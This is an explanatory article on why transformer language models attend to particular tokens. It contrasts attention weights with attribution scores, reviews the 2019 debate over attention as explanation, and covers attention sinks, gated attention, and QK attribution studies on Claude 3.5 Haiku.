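# Why a language model attends to particular tokens: the limits of explanation and how to draw conclusions from attribution scores

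## How attention works and what an attribution score is

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Most large language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed for machine translation. Attention is the operation in a transformer that carries information from one place in the text to another, with more coming from some places than from others.

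Two kinds of number seem to show which parts of a text mattered most when a model produced a particular word. The model computes attention weights as it runs, while a researcher computes attribution scores afterwards, using some definition of how much each piece of the input contributed to the output. Neither fully explains why a large model weighs its input as it does, and nobody has a full explanation.

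### From text to vectors

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be whole words or smaller pieces of words, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains. The division can look arbitrary. In an example from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), "Ralph" is often a single token when a space precedes it, but splits into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph, where there is no space. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists 50,257 for GPT-2, from 2019, and 201,088 for gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. Importance scores attach to tokens, so a reader who wants one number for "Ralph" may have to combine two.

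The running example comes from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Sally".

A transformer first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. In the original transformer this list had 512 entries, and in large models it can have tens of thousands. The model also needs information about the order of the tokens. Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector that encoded position, while many later models build position into the attention step.

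This vector is the starting state of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to get the activations of its "neurons", and multiplies those by a second matrix. Both parts add their output to the stream, so whatever one layer writes stays there for later layers to read unless a later component writes the negative of it.

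After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by one more matrix to get a number for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. In the example, the final position is the second "Aunt", and the vector there has to produce a higher logit for "Sally" than for any other name. Only attention moves information between positions, so any information in this vector about the first sentence came through attention.

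### One attention head

An attention block consists of several attention heads that run side by side. Each head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one, and each has its own matrices, which the model acquired in training. Take a head at position $i$, the token that is attending. The head multiplies that token's residual-stream vector $x_i$ by a matrix $W_Q$ to get a query vector $q_i$. For every position $j$ up to and including $i$, it multiplies $x_j$ by another matrix $W_K$ to get a key vector $k_j$. The attention score for the pair is

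$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The dot product in the numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when query and key point the same way.

Vaswani and colleagues explain the division by $\sqrt{d}$ as follows. If the entries of the query and key vectors were independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product would have variance $d$. With $d = 64$, the typical dot product would be about 8 in size. Scores that far apart would put nearly all the weight on one token, and the head would then hardly respond to training. Dividing by 8 brings the typical size back to 1.

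Softmax converts the scores into attention weights:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

The weights on tokens up to position $i$ are positive and sum to 1. Later tokens get zero weight, because the model must predict the next token without access to it.

Suppose that a head at the second "Aunt" could attend to only three tokens, "Sally", "visiting" and "sad", with made-up scores of 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their total, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to all three scores would not change the weights, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding a fourth token with a score of 2, however, would lower the weight on "Sally" from 0.67 to 0.40, even though its own score stayed the same. Because a weight depends on the scores of all the tokens, explaining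 one token's score explains at most part of its weight.

### Where a head reads and what it copies

So far the head has only settled how much to take from each position. What it takes depends on two further matrices, $W_V$ and $W_O$. The head multiplies each $x_j$ by both of them, scales the result by the attention weight, and adds everything up:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O.$$

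*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) follows Elhage and colleagues in writing the head in this form because it shows the head's two separate circuits. The query-key (QK) circuit, the product of $W_Q$ and the transpose of $W_K$, determines where the head reads from. The output-value (OV) circuit, the product of $W_V$ and $W_O$, determines what the head copies and in what form it arrives.

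This separation causes a characteristic error, which Elhage and colleagues often found in very small transformers with a single attention layer and no MLPs. Suppose one head attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep" and so makes "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more probable. The QK circuit determines how strongly "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and the OV circuit determines how much attending to "keep" raises the probability of "mind" and "bay". Neither circuit uses all three words together, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

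An attention weight describes only the QK circuit. If the OV circuit maps a token's vector to nearly zero, the head can put a weight of 0.67 on that token and still add almost nothing from it to the residual stream.

### Thousands of heads, and vectors that hold other tokens

A language model can have thousands of heads. According to *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers of 64 heads, or 5,120 in all, and Mistral-Large has 88 layers of 96, or 8,448. On a prompt of 1,000 tokens, each head in the Llama model computes about half a million weights, and the whole model computes about 2.6 billion. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) reports that some current models interleave ordinary attention with layers that attend only to a window of nearby tokens, or with "linear" attention,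 which omits the softmax.

Heads in later layers read vectors that earlier heads have already altered, which is probably a bigger difficulty than the number of heads. In the running example, a head in an earlier layer copies information from the first "Aunt" to the token after it, so the vector at "Sally" now also records that "Aunt" came just before. A later head at the second "Aunt" can then use that information to attend to "Sally" and copy the name forward. Elhage and colleagues call these later heads induction heads. In their small models, induction heads appeared only when there were at least two attention layers, because the second step needs the first. Reporting that the model "attended to Sally" is therefore accurate but not very informative. Kamath and colleagues make the same complaint about their own earlier work, which could show that information had flowed from "Sally" but not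 why the heads had attended to that token.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) measured how quickly the vectors mix in BERT, an older model in which tokens attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. It used gradients, which measure how sensitive a vector is to small changes in each input token. After the first layer, a token's median contribution to its own vector was down to 30.6%, and it kept falling with depth, though the token usually remained the largest single contributor. Pictures that draw attention as lines between words are misleading because, past the first layer, the lines connect mixtures of words.

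Mixing does not necessarily destroy information. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that under standard random initialisation and training, two different prompts have probability zero of producing exactly the same vector at the last token. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their final vectors is a real-analytic (very smooth) function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of parameter values so thin that random initialisation has probability zero of landing in it. At least one parameter setting gives the two prompts different vectors, which rules out the first case. They also showed that training does not move a model into the thin set, and they found no identical vectors in billions of comparisons on six models. So the last vector in the Sally example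 almost certainly identifies the entire prompt, including "loved" and "visiting". The theorem does not show whether the model uses those words when it predicts "Sally".

### Features

People can't directly interpret a list of several thousand numbers, so researchers try to write each vector as a sum of features, which are directions that stand for something recognisable. For example, Kamath and colleagues found a feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" at the "Sally" token. Ferrando and colleagues admit that there is no agreed definition of a feature. Most researchers in the field concluded that single MLP neurons, the obvious candidates, were the wrong unit because many of them respond to several unrelated things.

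The usual alternative is to train a second, smaller network on the model's internal vectors. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector $x$ and computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $\sigma$ sets small values to zero. Training rewards the autoencoder for making $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping most entries of $f$ at zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is then a candidate feature, and the matching entry of $f$ measures how strongly it is present. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe an open collection for Google's Gemma 3 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million directions and a target of 10 to 150 active at a time. The collection also includes transcoders. A transcoder has the same form but a different target: it reads the input of an MLP and tries to reproduce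 the MLP's output, so that it imitates a step of computation where an autoencoder redescribes a state.

McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from whatever features the model really uses. That caution looks justified. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 openly available transcoders and found that features nearly coinciding with a single neuron accounted for roughly half of all feature activity in late layers. These features tended to reappear when training was repeated with a different random seed, but most others did not. In one dictionary of 256,000 features, only about 20,400 had a close match in a second run. Many of the unstable features are still interpretable, but each label applies to a feature in a particular dictionary, and it may be wrong to treat that feature as a part of the model.

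### Attribution scores

An attribution score relates the input to the output without describing the computation in between. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the general form, in which a method takes a model $f$ that returns a single number and an input $x$ with $d$ parts, and produces a list of $d$ numbers, $\phi(f, x)$, one for each part. ("Feature" in the title means a part of the input, not a direction inside the model.) For a language model, the parts are tokens. The model returns a logit for every token in its vocabulary, so we have to choose the single number that $f$ returns. In the running example, a natural choice is the logit of "Sally" at the last position.

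The crudest method is to delete a token and see how far the chosen number falls. If the logit of "Sally" were 9 on the full text and 4 without the first "Sally", that token would score 5. The score would be different if the researcher had measured the probability of "Sally" instead of its logit, or replaced the token with another name instead of deleting it. Sarpong and Commey surveyed such methods and concluded that all of them depend on assumptions. They also distinguish attribution from causal analysis, because most methods compare the input with a chosen reference, and the result counts as a causal effect only under further assumptions that researchers rarely state.

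Attribution scores and attention weights can easily differ. An attention weight is computed for one head and one pair of positions and is never negative, while an attribution score is computed for the whole model and one output and can be positive or negative. In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) show seven ways of scoring the words of one text for a sentiment classifier. All seven marked "questionable" as highly important, but only two showed that it pushed the classification towards negative. Only the two methods based on attention weights ranked "popular" first.

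Developers use attribution scores to debug wrong answers and to look for biases, as Ferrando and colleagues note. When a model is given documents to answer from, a reader may want to know whether the answer rests on them, and on which passage. An auditor may want to know whether an applicant's name affected a recommendation, and needs a finding that holds for many applicants. Because these needs differ, a score that suits one of these people may be useless to the others.

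## Settling which question is being asked

"Why did the model attend to this token?" can mean at least four things, and people often answer one of them with evidence that bears on another. For the token "Sally" in the running example, they are:

- The weight question: how much attention did "Sally" get? Anyone who can see the model's internals can read this off, for one head and one attending position at a time.
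- The effect question: how much did "Sally" change the output? This takes a comparison between two runs of the model, one of them with the token removed, replaced or cut off from the attending position.
- The mechanism question: what inside the model made the attention score for "Sally" high? The evidence is a breakdown of the score into parts (QK attributions do this with features), plus experiments that change one part and check whether the score moves.
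- The training question: why did training produce a head that behaves this way? One finished model can't settle this. It takes models trained under different conditions, or a proof about what a given design can compute.

Most people who look at a picture that shades words by attention weight want to know how much each word affected the model's output, but the shading shows only the weights.

### A large weight on a short vector

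A token can get a large attention weight and still contribute little to a head's output, because the head multiplies each weight by the vector it copies from that token. If a head gives one token a weight of 0.7 and copies a vector of length 0.1 from it, the token adds a vector of length 0.07 to the residual stream. If another token gets a weight of only 0.1 but its copied vector has length 3, it adds a vector of length 0.3, more than four times as long. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, credits Kobayashi and colleagues (2020) with the observation that a token's contribution to a head's output is this product, not the weight alone.

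Even the product doesn't measure the effect on the output. The longer vector may point in a direction that makes no difference to the logit of "Sally", or another head may add a vector that cancels it. To find out, someone has to change something and see whether the output changes.

### The 2019 dispute

Three papers tried this in 2019 on models much simpler than today's. Many text classifiers of the time used a recurrent network, which reads the words in order and updates a vector after each one. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of the vectors from every step, and a final layer turned the average into a prediction. Researchers often presented the attention weights as the reason for the prediction.

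Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a model's predictions, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

To check agreement, Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight, by gradient, and by leave-one-out importance, which is the change in the prediction when one word is deleted. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDb film reviews, attention had a mean τ of 0.37 with the gradient and about 0.30 with leave-one-out. A τ of 0.37 means that the two rankings put a little over two-thirds of word pairs in the same order, where chance would give half. When the task was to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, attention's τ with the gradient was about 0.1. Gradients and leave-one-out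 scores generally agreed with each other better than either did with attention. Jain and Wallace admitted that a long tail of irrelevant words could be lowering τ, but those words should then have lowered the agreement between the other two measures as well.

For the other test, the researchers froze the rest of the model and changed the attention weights. They shuffled the weights at random, and they also searched for the set most different from the original that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste". A different set emphasised "was", but the model's output stayed at 0.01, which is firmly negative. They found such alternatives for a large number of texts. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where a few words reveal the diagnosis and moving attention off them changed the answer.

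Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test, asking only whether attention weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, regardless of which words those vectors came from. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the classification changed. In models that attend to whole sentences, neither deleting the top-weighted sentence nor deleting a random one changed the decision for 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset. That may only mean that documents contain redundant information, so they also deleted items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the decision changed. A good ranking should require few deletions. In every model that mixed information between words before the attention layer, the number of documents for which the gradient ranking needed fewer deletions was at least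 1.6 times the number for which the attention ranking did.

Both papers also tested models that process each word separately before attention, and the weights did much better there. In Jain and Wallace's tests, τ between the attention weights and the gradient rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on IMDb. In Serrano and Smith's, attention generally matched or beat the gradient ranking. This suggests that much of the trouble came from the recurrent network, which had already spread each word's information over its neighbours before the attention layer assigned weights.

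Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation test convincing and went after the alternative weights. A trained model computes its weights with a component that learned alongside everything else. Jain and Wallace had cut that component out and put in weights from random shuffling or an automated search, separately for each text. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and the classifier boils them down to one number, so it is no surprise that many sets of weights give the same number. Nobody had shown that a trained model would ever produce them. (Jain and Wallace had conceded that the alternative weights might be unlikely ones for the model.)

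Their own experiments partly supported each side. They first forced the model to weigh all words equally. On a news dataset, the model then scored 0.960 on F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, compared with 0.964 with learned attention. The model hardly needs the learned weights on that dataset, so tampering with them proves little. On the diabetes task, equal weights lowered F1 from 0.775 to 0.706.

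Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained a complete second model, an adversarial one, to match the first one's predictions while attending as differently as possible. On IMDb, one such model scored as well as the original (0.906), with attention weights that differed from the original's by 0.405 on a scale whose maximum is 0.69. The differences were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace found by searching text by text. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained a simple network, which sees each word in isolation, to classify reviews using fixed weights from other models. On IMDb it scored 0.905 with the original model's weights and 0.700 with an adversarial model's, compared with 0.888 when it learned its own. The pattern held on three of the four datasets.

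Later work also questioned the trained adversary. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) argued that a model that must copy another's mistakes will tend to learn the same patterns in the data and so attend to similar tokens, which makes alternatives look rarer than they are. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reported that training an adversary failed to produce different attention on question answering and inference tasks, so the evidence for trained alternatives comes from classification.

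The two sides disagreed less than their papers' titles suggest. None of the three 2019 papers found that we can reliably answer the effect question from attention weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights are not arbitrary, because they hold good enough information about which words matter for a second model to use. In their words, attention provides "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation".

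The numbers do not transfer to today's language models. These classifiers had one or two attention layers, which fed almost directly into the prediction. A current model has thousands of heads, and a token that gets little weight in one head can still affect the output through another. Serrano and Smith warned that multi-headed attention might behave differently, and that a flipped decision is too crude a signal for a model that chooses among many thousands of tokens. Their explanation for the gap still applies, probably more strongly, because a transformer mixes its vectors again at every layer. Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint also applies, since an experiment that puts a model into a state it would never reach by itself may reveal little about what the model normally does. The link between weight and effect therefore needs to be measured in each new model, head by head if necessary, before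 anyone uses the weights as a score.

### The attention sink

The clearest case of weight without content is the attention sink, which these classifiers did not have. In most large language models, many heads put most of their weight on the first token of the text, whatever it is. That token is often a special marker that opens every text and has no meaning of its own.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) counted the attention heads that give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8. In Llama 3.1, these made up 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% (about 12,600 heads) in the 405-billion model. Anyone who averaged attention over all the heads of the largest model would find that the first token, an opening marker, was the most "important" one in nearly every prompt.

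One head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the opening marker. Barbero and colleagues measured the vectors that the head would copy and found that the marker's was the shortest and the apostrophe's the longest. When there is no apostrophe, the head therefore puts its weight where it has almost no effect, as with the token with weight 0.7 in the example above.

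The sink token does affect the model's predictions. In one of the small models that Barbero and colleagues trained with the marker always in first place, deleting the marker raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. On a typical token, the probability of the right answer fell by a factor of more than 100. The worked example shows one reason. If the token with weight 0.7 disappears, the remaining weights must still sum to 1, so the weight of 0.1 grows to 0.33 and that token's contribution grows from 0.3 to 1. The head then writes a long vector where it used to write a short one. Removing only the sink's content has little effect, so an answer to the effect question has to specify whether the experiment removed the content or the whole token.

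Some sinks carry information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of sink in vision transformers, which process patches of an image instead of words. The two kinds look identical in a picture of the attention weights. In some heads, the sink's copied vector was less than a fifth of the usual length. Setting that vector to zero changed little, but blocking attention to the sink was disruptive. In other heads, the vector had ordinary length, and the head was adding roughly the same information to every position at once. It is less clear whether language models have this second kind to the same degree, but the attention weights alone would not be enough to tell.

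### How GPT-2 produces its sink

The mechanism question has an unusually good answer for one small model. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, worked on the version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. GPT-2 adds a fixed vector $b_Q$, called a bias, to every query, so the attention score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W_Q)\cdot k_j + b_Q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

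The second term does not depend on the attending token $i$, so it raises or lowers the score of token $j$ by the same amount for every token that attends to it. In most of the deeper layers, this term is far larger for the first position than for any other.

The cause is how GPT-2 encodes token order. The model starts by adding a learned position vector to each token's embedding. The first layer's MLP turns the vector for position 1 into one with three entries more than 15 standard deviations from the average. The key matrix and the query bias together give the most weight to those same entries, which greatly increases the attention score for position 1 in many heads.

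Ran-Milo and colleagues then broke the parts one at a time on 300 short passages of prose, mathematics and code. They measured the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of each passage to the first token.

| Change to the model | Average weight on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Blank out the first token's own content | 0.561 |
| Give position 1 the position vector of position 2 | 0.017 |
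| Swap the position signals of 1 and 2 after the first MLP | 0.035 |
| Swap the raw position vectors at the same point | 0.557 |
| Set the query bias to zero | 0.251 |
| Zero the three matching columns of the key matrix | 0.367 |
| Zero three random columns | 0.563 |

The controls make this evidence more convincing than a correlation would be. Blanking the token's content doesn't change the sink, so the sink depends on the token's position and not on the word. Zeroing random columns doesn't change it either, so the three special entries matter. But the explanation is incomplete. Much of the sink remains without the query bias, so something else must be producing that part.

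This account also covers only GPT-2. Many models without a query bias still have sinks, as do others without position vectors or without MLPs. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that different designs produce the same behaviour through different circuits, and say that they have explained how the sink works but not why it is there.

### Why training produces sinks

Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer blends the vectors of different tokens, and after many layers, or over a long text, the vectors can become too similar for the model to distinguish the tokens. A head that attends to the sink limits this blending because it adds almost nothing to a token's vector.

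Their evidence varies in strength. They changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the effect spread much further through the layers when they removed the opening marker. This fits the theory, but a model that relies on its marker may behave oddly without it for other reasons. Sinks also grow with model size in the Llama family, which fits too, though the three finished models may differ in more than size. The best evidence comes from models of about 120 million parameters that they trained themselves, varying the length of the training texts while keeping the total amount of text the same. Models trained on texts of 128 tokens developed essentially no sinks, while those trained on longer texts developed many. In further runs, sinks also formed on the first token when it was an ordinary word.

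*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) analyzes an artificial task in which a model must output the average of the tokens so far when a special trigger token appears, and zero at every other position. Softmax makes the weights sum to 1, so a head can output zero only by putting its weight on a token whose copied vector is close to zero. This has to be the opening token, because the vectors copied from ordinary tokens must carry the content that is averaged at the trigger. Ran-Milo proves that any one-layer softmax model that does this task accurately enough must put nearly all its weight on the opening token at every position without a trigger. For deeper models, the theorem guarantees only that a sink appears in some layer at some position. If the model replaces softmax with a function that lets all the weights be zero, it can do the task perfectly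 with no sink.

So softmax makes sinks necessary for this task, which resembles what the apostrophe head does. The theorem does not show that every sink in a large model exists for this reason, but it predicts that sinks should shrink if heads have another way to output nothing.

In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added a gate to each attention head. The model computes a set of factors between 0 and 1 from the attending token and multiplies the head's output by them. In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gates reduced the share of attention on the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. The share fell only to 30.1% when all heads had to share one gate, and to 29.7% when the gate depended on the attended-to tokens instead. Wang found a similar difference in models of 10 to 350 million parameters, where gates removed the sink if they depended on the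 attending token but not if they depended only on the copied vector. This is what one would expect if the sink's function is to let a head contribute little at some positions and not at others.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a different remedy, which also changes how to read their attention weights. Each head has a learned number $b$, and the model adds $e^{b}$ to the denominator of the softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

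The weights on real tokens now sum to less than 1. In the earlier example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With $b = 3$ the weights become 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the remaining 0.64 is not assigned to any token. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that this is exactly ordinary softmax multiplied by a gate, here 0.36. The ranking of the tokens stays the same, but a weight of 0.24 in such a model means something different from 0.24 in a model whose weights sum to 1.

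Gating leaves some questions about attention sinks open. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) notes that the evidence from Qiu and colleagues covers only models of up to 15 billion parameters and texts of up to 128,000 tokens. In the vision models of Fesser and colleagues, gating eliminated the idle sinks but increased the broadcasting ones. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (November 2026) says it is still unclear how such gates suppress sinks.

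Even so, the training question has a reasonable partial answer here. Softmax does not let a head attend to nothing, which heads often need to do, so training leads them to attend to a token whose copied vector is near zero. This explanation holds across models with different circuits, including some for which nobody has worked out what makes the first token's score high. Conversely, researchers traced the GPT-2 circuit without settling why it formed.

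The sink is also an easy case for the mechanism question, because the part of the score that produces it in GPT-2 does not depend on the attending token. The score from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally", however, depends on what the model has stored at both positions.

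## Tracing why a head attended to a token

Kamath and colleagues set out to fill two gaps in attribution graphs, a method Anthropic had already published. An attribution graph maps how a model produced one word on one prompt. Its nodes are features, and each edge measures how much one feature contributed to a feature in a later layer. To keep these contributions easy to compute, Anthropic's researchers treated the attention weights from the run as constants, so the graph didn't show why a head had attended to "Sally". Each edge also combined the contributions of all the heads that could have carried information between two features, so the graph didn't show which heads had done so. On many prompts, these gaps made the graph useless.

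### Splitting a score into pairs of features

An attention score is bilinear, meaning that if one token's vector stays fixed, the score is linear in the other's. So if each vector is a sum of parts, the score is the sum of the contributions from every pair of parts, just as $(a+b)(c+d)$ expands into $ac+ad+bc+bd$. QK attribution applies this to features. Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, which let them write the vectors of the attending token $i$ and the attended-to token $j$ as

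$$x_i = \sum_a f_a u_a + b + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_c g_c u_c + b + \varepsilon_j.$$

Here $u_a$ and $u_c$ are feature directions, $f_a$ and $g_c$ are the strengths of those features at the two tokens, $b$ is the autoencoder's fixed bias, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to reproduce. With $M = W_Q W_K^\top / \sqrt{d}$, the attention score becomes

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,c} f_a g_c\,(u_a M u_c^\top) + \sum_a f_a\,(u_a M b^\top) + \sum_c g_c\,(b M u_c^\top) + b M b^\top + (\text{terms containing } \varepsilon).$$

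The first sum covers pairs of features. The next two sums cover pairs with a feature on one side and the bias on the other. The error terms account for the rest, so the total equals the score exactly. The researcher then sorts the terms by size and reads the labels of the features in the largest ones.

Suppose that one head at the second "Aunt" gives "Sally" a score of 6.0, made up of four terms. A pair of features that matches any name contributes 3.0, a pair that matches names of aunts and uncles contributes 2.0, the query-side bias paired with a feature for names contributes 0.5, and the error terms contribute 0.5. Suppose also that the text mentions a friend called Tom, and that the head gives "Tom" a score of 5.0. Softmax over these two tokens gives "Sally" a weight of $e^6/(e^6+e^5)$, or 0.73. Without the 2.0 term, "Sally" would score 4.0 and its weight would fall to 0.27. The aunt-and-uncle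 pair makes up only a third of the score for "Sally", but without it most of the weight would go to "Tom", which a reader couldn't tell from the terms for "Sally" alone.

Real lists are much longer. With 50 active features at each token, there are 2,500 feature pairs before counting the bias and error terms. The method is practical only if a few pairs dominate, and there is some evidence that they do. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) plotted the interactions between features active at two positions of an example text and found them quite sparse, with one pair far stronger than the rest. (A crosscoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for several layers.)

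The same paper first splits each query and key into an average part and a token-specific part, which makes the score a sum of four terms. The term that combines the average query with the token-specific part of the key shows which tokens the head favours regardless of which token is attending. GPT-2's attention sink comes largely from a term of this kind.

Normalisation and rotary position embeddings complicate the formula. Most models normalise a token's vector before a head uses it, so the researcher has to rescale the features in the same way. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on its token's position. The matrix $M$ then changes with the distance between the tokens, so the score depends partly on positions that no feature in the residual stream represents.

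### Finding the heads that matter

A model with thousands of heads has thousands of scores for the same pair of tokens, and most of them have little to do with the output. Kamath and colleagues therefore compute a head loading for each edge in the attribution graph, which measures how much each head contributed to it. Take a source feature at position $j$ with strength $g$ and direction $u$, and a target feature one layer later at position $i$ with strength $f$ and direction $w$. The loading of head $h$ is

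$$L_h = g f\,(u\, W_V^h W_O^h\, w^\top)\; a^h_{ij}.$$

The part in brackets measures how well the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature, and $a^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight. A head with a large attention weight but an irrelevant OV circuit gets a loading near zero, so this step filters out attention that doesn't contribute to the edge.

The formula works only if the edge crosses a single attention layer. Between features several layers apart, information could pass through many chains of heads, and the number of chains grows exponentially with the number of layers. Using features from every layer avoids this problem, but the contributions that pass through MLPs are then no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt being studied.

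### Cases from Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues traced the attention in both steps of the Sally example. In the first step, where heads at "Sally" attend to the first "Aunt", the attention scores come mostly from a "first name" feature at "Sally" paired with a "title preceding name" feature at "Aunt", which also responds to words like "Mr.". In the second step, heads at the second "Aunt" attend back to "Sally" because they tend to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

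To test the second step, the researchers took the heads with high loadings between the two tokens, about 3% to 10% of all heads. They scaled the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" up or down (called steering), but only where those heads computed their attention scores, leaving what the heads copied unchanged. When they removed the feature, Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". This is good evidence that the feature matters for attention, because the change could reach the output only through the attention weights.

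Kamath and colleagues suspect that they had to steer so many heads because, when one head stops attending to "Sally", heads in later layers make up for it. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, steering fewer than half as many heads had the same effect.

Several feature pairs can contribute to an attention score at once. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary", Haiku continued with "Sue". "Mary" features on the query side interacted with "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side, while "name of an aunt or uncle" features on both sides interacted with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt or uncle", were weak. The head therefore matched on two separate grounds, and a single label for the score would have left one out.

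In the multiple-choice example, Haiku was asked what year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and answered "B". The old graph had an edge from the "B" token to the "B" output, but this did not explain why the model preferred B to A. The new analysis found heads that attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. Part of their score came from the query-side bias, so they tend to attend to correct answers in any context, and do so more strongly when the model has to answer a multiple-choice question. The researchers tested this by turning down "correct answer" on the key side of option B and, in further runs, also adding it to option A or option C. They report that these tests supported the mechanism. They could not fully trace where the "correct answer" feature came from, because error terms hid some of its inputs.

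Kamath and colleagues studied how a model answers a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. They found two sets of heads that attend from the colour word to "banana". In "concordance heads", the pair of yellow and banana features raises the attention score and the pair of red and banana features lowers it. In "discordance heads", these effects are reversed. The concordance heads then write a feature for plausible properties, which leads to "Yes", and the discordance heads write one for discordant statements, which leads to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence that the model works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the stated colour.

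In the steering test, the prompt still said that the banana was yellow. The researchers added a "red" feature and reduced a "yellow" one on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped from "Yes" to "No". In further tests, scaling up the output of even one such head could flip the answer. The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23 by matching "numbers separated by an interval of 5" with the second number in the sum, again with no clear sign that the model had first computed the answer.

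The researchers chose the prompts in these cases, and outsiders can't inspect the model's internals. The steering tests also put the model into states it might never reach on its own, which was Wiegreffe and Pinter's complaint about the 2019 experiments. Changing the text avoids that problem. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for studying a model's heads over many texts, gives an example from the same version of Haiku. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". The largest term in the QK attribution paired an Ivory Coast feature with a Zambia feature. An earlier head had attended from this "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and copied the Zambia feature to the "a".

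The attribution suggested that the head attends between places that don't belong together. Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the attention weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, as predicted. With 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27, which shows that something about "Ivory Coast" itself also mattered. They also wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the cities was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the others.

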